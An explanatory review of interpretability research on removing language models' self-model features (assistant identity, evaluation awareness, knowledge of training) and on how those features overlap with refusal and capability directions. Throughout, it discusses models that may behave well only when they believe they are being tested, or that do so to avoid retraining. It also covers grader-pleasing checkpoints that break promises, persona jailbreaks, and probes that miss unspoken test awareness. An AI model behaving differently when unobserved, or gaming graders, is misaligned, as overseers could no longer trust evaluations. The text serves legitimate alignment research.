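# Entanglement of self-model features with helpfulness and capability features in language models

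## Why researchers remove a model's representation of itself

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these networks on huge collections of text, then on examples and feedback until they work as assistants that answer questions, write code and decline dangerous requests. During training, the network also forms a self-model, which is its set of internal representations of its own situation, such as that it is an AI assistant, that a company trained it, and that someone may be testing it.

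Researchers remove parts of a language model's self-model, its representation of itself, while the model is running and observe how its behavior changes. They want to know why the model behaves well, meaning that it helps, is honest and refuses harmful requests. But the self-model is not stored separately. The same internal quantities can represent part of the self-model and part of helpfulness, refusal or general ability, so changing one also changes the other. This entanglement makes the results of removal hard to interpret.

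### Two motives, one behavior

Two models might both refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, one because training gave it something like an aversion to helping people kill, and the other because it expects that a model that complies will fail a test and be retrained or replaced by its developer. (Words like "expects" are shorthand here for internal states that carry information and affect output.) *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why a model might fake good behavior during a test: to improve its chances of being deployed, and to avoid further training that would change its values or abilities.

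Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two models because both pass, and adding more tests does not help. The difference would show up when the second model concludes that nobody is checking, which is when developers most need it to behave well.

Getting the right output for the wrong reason is an old problem in machine learning. One well-known pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray, because the hospital predicted the disease in its training data. A language model can take a similar shortcut by producing what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined successive checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. It found that the checkpoints increasingly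 did what they believed the grader rewarded, against the wishes of users and developers.

Examining a model's internal states can reveal things that its behavior doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model responded well, declining to make the user's major life decisions and repeatedly directing the user to a therapist and the people in their life. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but when Anthropic used a tool to translate an early version's internal states into English descriptions, one read "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

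The readout cannot show whether the model gave good advice because it thought the conversation was a test. In other transcripts, the same tool indicated that the model took a situation for a test of whether it would refuse, but the model complied anyway. So a model can represent being under test without behaving well. The effect of test awareness is also unclear in the next version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's pipeline connected internal test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behavior.

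To measure how a representation influences behavior, researchers have to change it. The easiest way is to tell the model in its prompt that it is in a test, but results so far disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling agents about the evaluation made no significant difference. Telling agents what the evaluation measured did change their behavior, and correct and incorrect statements moved performance in opposite directions.

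A deeper weakness of prompts is that a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the o3 experiments, avoids this by changing beliefs through training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented articles and memos about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, compared with 9% after learning that it rewards honesty. They argue that this counts as a measurement only if the intervention changes that one belief and leaves the model's other beliefs and tendencies alone.

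Removing a model's representation of itself is more direct than giving the model a different belief about its situation. Removal must be just as precise, but that precision is much harder to achieve.

### Activations, directions and ways to edit them

A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes while it processes a text are called its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

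A single number in these vectors rarely has a meaning on its own, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations along which some property varies. A direction can combine several of the numbers, just as northeast on a map combines north and east. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, often as a direction.

The simplest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used it to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, spoken or unspoken, that someone is testing it. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. The two prompts in a pair posed the same task, but one framed it as real use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You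 are talking to an AI evaluator:"). They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the test version from the real-use version and averaged over the pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$, and $\hat v$ is the same direction scaled to length one. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two prompts share, such as topic or style. It is meant to leave the difference between real use and a test, but it also leaves anything else that differs consistently between the two framings.

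The direction can then serve as a linear probe, which detects a property from a weighted sum of the activations. For each new prompt, Heidari and colleagues took the dot product $a(x)\cdot\hat v$. A high score meant that the activation looked like real use, and a low score meant that it looked like a test. (Other probes learn their weights from labeled examples, as in ordinary regression.) In each of the six models they examined, the score at the best layer distinguished benchmark questions from real user chats better than chance. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but not whether the model uses it.

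Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. This second, smaller network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit has its own direction, and researchers name it by reading the texts on which it fires. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes one that fires when a model expresses worry that a low rating "could lead to modifications" of future versions. The same unit also fires on text that removes the worry, such as an assurance that nobody will rate the conversation, and the paper interprets it as a unit for reasoning about ratings. Because these names are human interpretations, a hasty reader could easily have called this unit "fear of retraining".

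Both kinds of direction can be used to change a running model. Steering adds a vector to the activations:

$$a' = a + c\,\hat v$$

A positive $c$ pushes the model toward the property and a negative $c$ pushes it away. When Heidari and colleagues steered toward the test-like end of their direction, three of the four models they steered spoke more openly of being under evaluation. Ablation takes something out. To ablate a direction, researchers measure how much of the activation lies along it and subtract exactly that much:

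$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The result has no component along $\hat v$. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron or an autoencoder unit by setting it to zero or to a reference value such as its average. Concept erasure methods such as LEACE go further by transforming the activations so that no linear probe can recover a labeled concept better than a constant guess.

Steering against a property is easy to confuse with ablating it, and studies often steer where their argument requires ablation. Steering subtracts the same amount everywhere, so on a prompt where the model only weakly represents that it is being tested, steering can overshoot and make the model strongly represent that it is in real use.

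### The removal test and its weak premise

With these tools the argument from removal is short.

1. A model behaves well on some set of prompts, and its activations on those prompts contain a self-model.
2. Researchers remove the self-model and leave everything else as it was.
3. Good conduct falls.
4. Therefore the self-model was helping to produce the good conduct.

If a model's behavior stays the same after its self-model is removed, the behavior did not depend on the self-model, provided that the removal worked and the model has no other copy of the information.

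Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The researchers steered against autoencoder features that had grown more active during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that when the researchers suppressed the feature for "fake or suspicious content", the model said much less often that it was in a test, and it misbehaved more. Hua, summarizing the same work, writes more cautiously that suppression sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports mixed effects across models, but a large one in Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when steered to be unaware that it was being tested.

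Unless suppressing the feature left everything else as it was, as step 2 requires, the results don't show that these models had been behaving well because they thought they were being tested. That condition can't be assumed, because a feature for fake or suspicious content presumably has other uses. A model might use it to notice a scam, or a cover story wrapped around a harmful request. Suppressing it may therefore increase misbehavior by making the model more gullible, whatever the model thinks about tests.

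Ablating a self-model direction can weaken refusal even if the model doesn't compute refusal from its self-model, because the two directions can overlap. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the self-model direction is $(1, 0)$, and the direction that drives refusal is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of $(3, 4)$ has a refusal score of $3\times0.6 + 4\times0.8 = 5$. Ablating the self-model direction leaves $(0, 4)$, which reduces the refusal score to 3.2, a loss of more than a third.

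Steering can also do much cruder damage. At some layers and strengths, it made Qwen3-32B, one of Heidari and colleagues' models, return empty responses. Højmark and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic that is harder to interpret, in which steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of its grader lowered the reward it earned in training. One would expect that drop whether the steering had stopped the model from tailoring its behavior to the grader or had made it worse at the tasks.

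An invented case puts the rival readings side by side. A model refuses 92 of 100 harmful requests. Researchers find its "I am an AI assistant" direction by difference in means, ablate it at every layer and run the requests again. Now the model refuses 60. Several things could have happened:

- The model had been refusing because it expected that an AI assistant that complied would face retraining, and it no longer represents itself as one.
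- It had learned that refusing such requests is what AI assistants do, and without the role it lost the habit, with no thought of tests or retraining involved.
- The ablated direction overlapped with the refusal direction (the average activation difference between harmful and harmless requests, which partly controls whether a model refuses), so the edit weakened refusal directly.
- The model became worse at recognizing that a request is harmful.
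- It became worse at everything, and the scoring program counted its muddled answers as compliance.
- Removing any direction of similar size would have disturbed the model enough to lower its refusals.

Only the first of these is the motive the researchers were looking for. The second is also a real effect of the self-model, but a model that refuses because it takes refusal to be part of its job is far less worrying than one that refuses to avoid retraining. The remaining four are collateral damage, changes that a removal causes in something other than its target. Researchers cannot tell the six apart by counting refusals. To do that, they would have to measure things they did not set out to change, such as whether the edited model can still do arithmetic and whether it still rates a request for nerve agent instructions as dangerous when asked directly.

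## Representations of being an assistant, of training and of being tested

Before researchers can test the effect of removing a model's representation of its own situation, they have to find that representation. In an early example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and found a feature that responded to dialogue and to the notion of an assistant. When asked who it was, the model normally called itself an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic, but with the feature fixed at minus two times its maximum value, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

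The model's identity changed but it still offered to help, as we would expect from a clean removal. But this was a single illustrative answer, and the intervention went beyond ablation by pushing the units below zero, which never happens when the model runs normally.

Templeton and colleagues also looked for units that responded to questions such as "What is it like to be you?" but not to a question about the weather. They found units for ghosts and souls, robots, AI escaping human control, people who insincerely say they are fine, and employees doing a service job. They warn against inferring the model's motives from these units, since a model might use a unit for harmful AI while explaining that its developer trained it to be harmless. If the self-model draws on such general concepts, ablating it would also affect how the model handles fiction, robots and customer service.

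### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located the assistant by comparing it with other characters a model can play. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. The 275 roles ranged from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive. For each role, they generated 1,200 responses by combining five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) with 240 questions. A separate language model judged how fully each response played the role. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over the responses that played the role, and separately over responses the model gave as itself.

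Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was near the evaluators' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the roles span 0 to 1. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either edge.

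The first component might mean something else in another model, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly as a difference in means:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar a_r$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar a_r$ is the average when it fully plays role $r$. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.)

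The subtraction keeps whatever separates the assistant from the average character, which includes much more than identity. Lu and colleagues compared the axis with directions for 240 traits and found "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" toward the assistant end and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" toward the other. In Llama, the traits closest to the default assistant included patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive. The best-studied direction for "I am the assistant" therefore also encodes a good deal about how to behave well, and ablating it would remove some of the good conduct along with some of the identity.

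The mixture seems to exist before assistant training, in the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma responses written by the assistant version and repeated the analysis. The top three components matched those of the assistant version, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since both versions were reading the same text.

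In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of two base models and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The completions shifted toward supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious callings. After "I would describe myself as", the models more often wrote words like "friendly" and "kind". They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the original training text, and that the association with being an AI came later.

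Steering a model along the axis changes what it says about itself. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that assigned the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same requests without a persona produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, while steering away from it increased them only slightly. When steered toward the assistant, the model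 usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott where it had suggested cyberattacks.

Leaving the assistant persona does not by itself make a model harmful. In another experiment, the model played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon. If ablating a model's identity worsens its conduct, the size of the effect may therefore depend on which character replaces the assistant.

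### Capping the axis

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the activation's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along it, and $\tau$ is the floor. If the position is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3 below the floor, the formula adds $3v$, which raises it to $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of default and role-playing responses, which is roughly where the average assistant response lies. They applied the cap at eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama.

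Harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The researchers checked for side effects with four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. Overall performance did not fall, and some settings slightly improved some scores. These figures probably make capping look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor using the same trade-off between jailbreaks and benchmarks.

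Ablating the axis may reduce capabilities more than capping it does. Capping restores the assistant persona only where the model has drifted away from it, and a model solving a school mathematics problem has probably not drifted far. Ablation would remove the axis from every response, including those where the assistant persona helps.

An axis extracted in English may also miss much of the persona in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted Qwen3-32B's axis separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise cannot explain most of that gap, since two independent Swahili extractions agreed at 0.886. But no human checked the machine translations.

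The English and Swahili directions have a cosine of 0.378, so ablating the English one would leave about 93% of the length of the Swahili one ($\sqrt{1-0.378^2} \approx 0.93$). The difference also had a modest effect on behavior. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant during persona jailbreaks, using a language's own axis produced a harmful-answer rate 2.1 percentage points higher than using the English axis.

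### Separate features for identity and helpful habits

An axis averages over everything that sets the assistant apart. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break that average into individual units in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They recorded which units were active when the model answered as itself, when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy, and when it wrote a story. They discarded units that fired too rarely, fired about equally across settings or depended on the exact wording of the prompt, which left 529 units across three layers. They then steered each unit up and down on 12 prompts, and a language model described what changed.

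Fifteen units pushed other speakers toward the assistant:

- Four brought in the assistant itself, which commented on how it would play the part or write the story.
- Five gave a character something of the assistant's nature, such as being a language model or, in a late layer, being Gemma, developed by Google.
- Six gave a character the assistant's habits without changing who it was, so that it kept asking whether it could help, or comforted the user.

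None of 150 random directions of similar strength had any of these effects. A model's identity and its conduct are at least partly in different units, which Lu and colleagues could not have shown with their axis. This separation is good news for anyone who wants to remove the identity without changing the conduct.

Separate units can still be active together. The habit units fired in 82% of samples on average when the model answered as itself and in 57% when it played a character. An early unit for being a language model fired in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, that early unit was the only identity or habit unit that fired in more than 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of the assistant that story characters lack. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

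Part of the contrast may come from whether there is a user to respond to. The researchers built the assistant and role-play prompts from emotional remarks, and the unit for validating a user's feelings fired in at least 99.5% of samples for every speaker, including the dog. A story has no upset user to comfort.

In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating a single unit rarely changed the behavior they already knew it was tied to. They attribute this to redundancy, because several units may share one representation and the model can recover the same information from other tokens. If ablating one unit has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the representation didn't matter.

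They also found no unit for the assistant's plain way of speaking, which appeared when units for immersive storytelling were off. One of these storytelling units fired in every story sample but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples, and suppressing it brought back the assistant's usual speech. To that extent, the assistant persona is the absence of storytelling activity, so there is no unit for it to ablate.

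### Voices that say "I"

What a model says about itself also depends on how developers format its input. A chat template is the fixed markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight small open-weight models with and without the template, using prompts that invited them to describe themselves. With the template, the models used a disclaimer voice ("I'm just an AI") in 53% of responses and an experiential voice ("I feel") in 1%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%.

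In three of the models, Maczan used difference in means to extract one direction for the disclaimer voice and another for the experiential voice. The cosine between them was between 0.17 and 0.44, whereas it would be near −1 if the voices were opposite ends of a single scale. Steering against the disclaimer direction reduced disclaimers but mostly left the experiential voice unchanged. So a model that stops denying that it has feelings has not necessarily started claiming them, and a researcher who ablates one voice should not expect to remove the other.

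A random vector of the same length as the disclaimer direction, used as a control, had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered it by only 10. Maczan has no confirmed explanation. Adding the disclaimer direction raised Qwen's rate from 40% to 70%, so the direction does affect disclaimers, but a fall in Qwen's rate could come from almost any disturbance.

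In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used sparse autoencoders to identify eleven "self-features" in Llama 3.1 8B and another eleven in Gemma 2 9B. They found the most assistant-like one in Llama by contrasting phrases such as "You are an AI assistant" with phrases such as "I felt the cold". Amplifying this feature made the model sound more like an institutional helper.

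Suppressing this feature had much less effect than one might expect. At ten strengths, on three prompts about the model's identity or inner life, Llama kept denying that it had experiences. Under stronger suppression, it named the wrong company as its developer and then began repeating tokens. Llama sometimes stopped denying experiences when the researchers also amplified another feature with a reverent, grateful tone. Even then, only 1 of 25 responses gave a substantive first-person account without opening with a disclaimer.

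Suppressing this one feature did not end first-person agency either, and the model could still write coherently as "I". Suppressing all eleven features together also left the output coherent at first, but when the strength was doubled, the model's output on an email-writing task collapsed into repeated brackets. Presa and de Oliveira infer that the cluster jointly supports first-person agency. However, very large edits can break a model regardless of their direction. Supporting the inference would require a control showing that the output stays coherent when eleven unrelated features are suppressed equally strongly.

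The label "self-feature" also covers more than the self-model. One of the eleven corresponds to a narrator describing life on an assembly line in post-war Detroit, and another to a man called Leon speaking in 1913. These are ways of writing in the first person, and most of them carry no information about the model's actual situation.

### What probes for evaluation awareness detect

To find out whether a model recognizes a test, researchers can ask it, read its written reasoning or read its activations. The first two methods can give very different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned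 being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Activations are the remaining option, because written reasoning can leave recognition out and a question can prompt a suspicion that the model did not have before.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built some of the first probes for evaluation awareness. They computed the difference in means between testing and deployment contexts for six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. They compared these with random probes and with simple classifiers based only on prompt length or special tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grows predictably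 with model size.

Heidari and colleagues built their probes from the 16 prompt pairs described earlier and evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one. Chance is 0.5, and the probes exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model. But the probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. Their rank correlation with such mentions stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted them at least as well. Part of the reason may be that the models hardly ever mentioned being tested, with at least 93.9% of responses showing no sign of awareness.

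A probe with a high score may also be detecting a prompt's format rather than its purpose, since benchmarks look different from ordinary conversation, with lettered options and tidy word problems. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first training a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real user chats. A second, "paired" probe was also trained on chat-like prompts from a dialogue test and real user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as a test.

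| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat-like prompts from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected almost nothing but benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely affected it. Ablating its direction would mostly remove the model's representation of multiple-choice questions and word problems, and that removal could explain any change in behavior.

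Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the real difference in context, but this is less certain than it appears from the table. The two kinds of test prompt and two kinds of user prompt came from particular datasets, and Devbunova scored the probe on held-out examples from the same ones, so it may have learned to recognize the datasets.

Its results on safety tests give another reason for doubt. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. Devbunova reports that Nguyen and colleagues' probes, in contrast, consistently flagged safety benchmarks. Both groups call what they measure evaluation awareness, but they used different models and training prompts, and their probes may well detect different things.

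A more basic problem is that nobody knows which prompts a model takes to be tests. It may miss that a benchmark question is a test, or mistake a real user's strange request for one. Donnelly and colleagues tried to find out by training Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it detected a test. They fine-tuned it on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave the symbol and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning.

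The result is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a property they want to study. When the prompt identified it as one of the invented models but did not mention a test, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and to 5.0% on HarmBench. When the prompt also said that the model was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%.

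Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested 10 linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens (which translates an activation into words the model is disposed to produce) and Activation Oracles (copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation). None predicted the symbol reliably better than chance.

This is a serious problem for anyone who picks an ablation target by its probe score, though the ground truth is also flawed. The training examples included the symbol with benchmark questions and omitted it from real chats, so the symbol may partly mean that a prompt looks like an exam. The researchers also built their detection tools on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model organism represents a test.

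### Knowledge of training

A model can represent being an assistant, being tested or being trained without representing the other two. In Heidari and colleagues' study, base versions of the Olmo models already separated benchmark questions from user chats before they were trained as assistants. Fine-tuning on example conversations strengthened the separation and changed its direction, which later training left almost unchanged. In Danilov and colleagues' study, a language-model feature was active in Gemma while it spoke as a dog. Neither result requires the model to represent that its answers might lead a developer to change it.

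A model that refuses in order to avoid retraining has to represent, in some form, that training happens and that its behavior affects the outcome. Researchers have mapped representations of training less well than those of being an assistant or of being tested.

The nearest direct evidence concerns a model's past training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode the order in which a model learned things. In the paper's experiment, a model trained on two batches of data in sequence, then fine-tuned to say which batch an alias came from, was right 79.8% of the time on aliases held out from the fine-tuning. Guessing would give about 50%. The model can therefore learn to use this information, but the experiment does not show that models use it in ordinary operation. Knowing which of two facts came first is also very different from expecting a bad answer to lead to retraining.

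Other findings are closer to that expectation but don't isolate it. The autoencoder unit for reasoning about ratings is not specific to worry about being modified. Anthropic also steered against Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers, but representing the grader is only part of knowing that the scores will change the model.

Using a difference in means to find a direction for knowledge of training would require pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer will be used to train the model. Such pairs are hard to write because telling a model that its answer will be used for training also tells it that it is an AI and that someone will probably judge what it says. The resulting direction would probably also reflect identity and test recognition.

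## How self-representations come to overlap with good conduct and ability

Ablating a model's self-model can damage its conduct for three reasons. The model may have too few dimensions to represent its self-model and its conduct separately. It may have learned both from the same examples, so a researcher looking for one finds a mixture. Or it may use its self-model to determine how to behave. Each case needs a different remedy, though the third may need none, because the researchers set out to find a model that behaves well because of its self-model.

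### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how it arises in networks small enough to understand completely.

Their network receives a list of numbers $x$, each standing for one feature. It compresses the list into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then tries to rebuild it:

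$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were always active, it stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

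Packing features this way causes interference, since an active feature makes its neighbors look slightly active too. But rare features seldom occur together, and a slightly negative $b$ lets the ReLU cut off small false signals. Interference is also easier to limit in large spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Interference also determines how much an ablation damages other features. Suppose that refusal is active with strength 1 along the unit direction $w$, and that later layers read it by taking the dot product with $w$. Ablating another unit direction $u$, at an angle $\theta$ to $w$, leaves a readout of

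$$\big(w - (w\cdot u)\,u\big)\cdot w = 1 - (w\cdot u)^2 = 1 - \cos^2\theta$$

A cosine of 0.3, about that of neighboring corners in the pentagon, leaves 0.91 of the signal. A cosine of 0.6, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, leaves 0.64.

Small losses add up when researchers remove many directions. If the directions are perpendicular to one another, the readout that remains is 1 minus the sum of their squared cosines with the refusal direction. Removing one direction with a cosine of 0.1 leaves 0.99, but removing fifty such directions leaves $1 - 50\times0.01 = 0.5$.

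Chance alone produces much smaller overlaps. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Ablating one random direction therefore removes about 0.02% of the refusal signal, ablating fifty removes about 1.2%, and removing half would take around 2,000.

These figures assume that only refusal is active. If the self-model is also active, with strength $s$, it adds $s\cos\theta$ to the refusal readout, and ablation also removes that contribution. If the self-model is ten times as strong as refusal, even a cosine of 0.016 shifts the readout by 0.16. But chance overlaps are as often negative as positive, so ablation should raise refusal about as often as it lowers it. Chance overlap therefore doesn't explain a drop that recurs across models.

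In Maczan's three models, even the lowest cosine between the disclaimer and experiential voices, 0.17, is about ten times the value expected by chance in models of that size. Part of the excess may arise because activations vary far more along some directions than others, so vectors computed from them have fewer effective dimensions in which to differ than random vectors do. Training can also push features together, or make them look closer than they are.

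### Correlated training

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, uses conversations in which the model, as an AI assistant, answers helpfully, admits what it doesn't know and declines dangerous requests. Few examples show an AI assistant behaving badly on purpose. This correlation between being an AI assistant and behaving well can affect both how the model stores features for each and how researchers measure them.

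In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together were represented at right angles when there was enough room. For example, when twenty features in two such groups of ten were represented in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular to each other. With less room, the network placed correlated features side by side. With even less, it merged two features $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and dropped the difference between them, so no ablation can remove one and leave the other.

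Real text has a richer pattern of correlations than these toy inputs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The network gave similar directions to words that occur together, so "December" partly activated "Christmas". Such interference was noise in the toy networks, but here it improved the reconstruction because a passage with one of these words often contains the other.

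When the network had 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters, such as sports and proper names. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions. Adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, brought them back. The penalty matters because giving each word its own full-length direction requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, while exploiting the correlations between words requires a total roughly equal to the number of dimensions.

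By the same logic, a language model might store "I am an AI assistant" close to "decline dangerous requests", because the first predicts the second well in post-training. This is an extrapolation, since Prieto and colleagues' network only reconstructs word lists without acting on them, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what their own results imply for real networks.

Measurement can create an overlap even if the model stores the features at right angles. Let $u$ be the self-model direction and $w$ a perpendicular direction for good conduct. If everything else cancels, the difference in means between texts by the assistant and other texts is

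$$v = \Delta_s\, u + \Delta_g\, w$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the difference in the average strength of the self-model between the two sets of texts, and $\Delta_g$ is the difference in the average strength of good conduct. The vector is pure self-model only if $\Delta_g$ is zero. If the two differences are equal, $v$ lies halfway between $u$ and $w$. Ablating it then halves a good-conduct signal that occurs alone, and when both signals are present at equal strength, it wipes out both.

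Trained probes have the same weakness. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the example of a probe for French, which could also learn to detect men if French texts were disproportionately about men. They instead define a concept's direction by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. This is possible for concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

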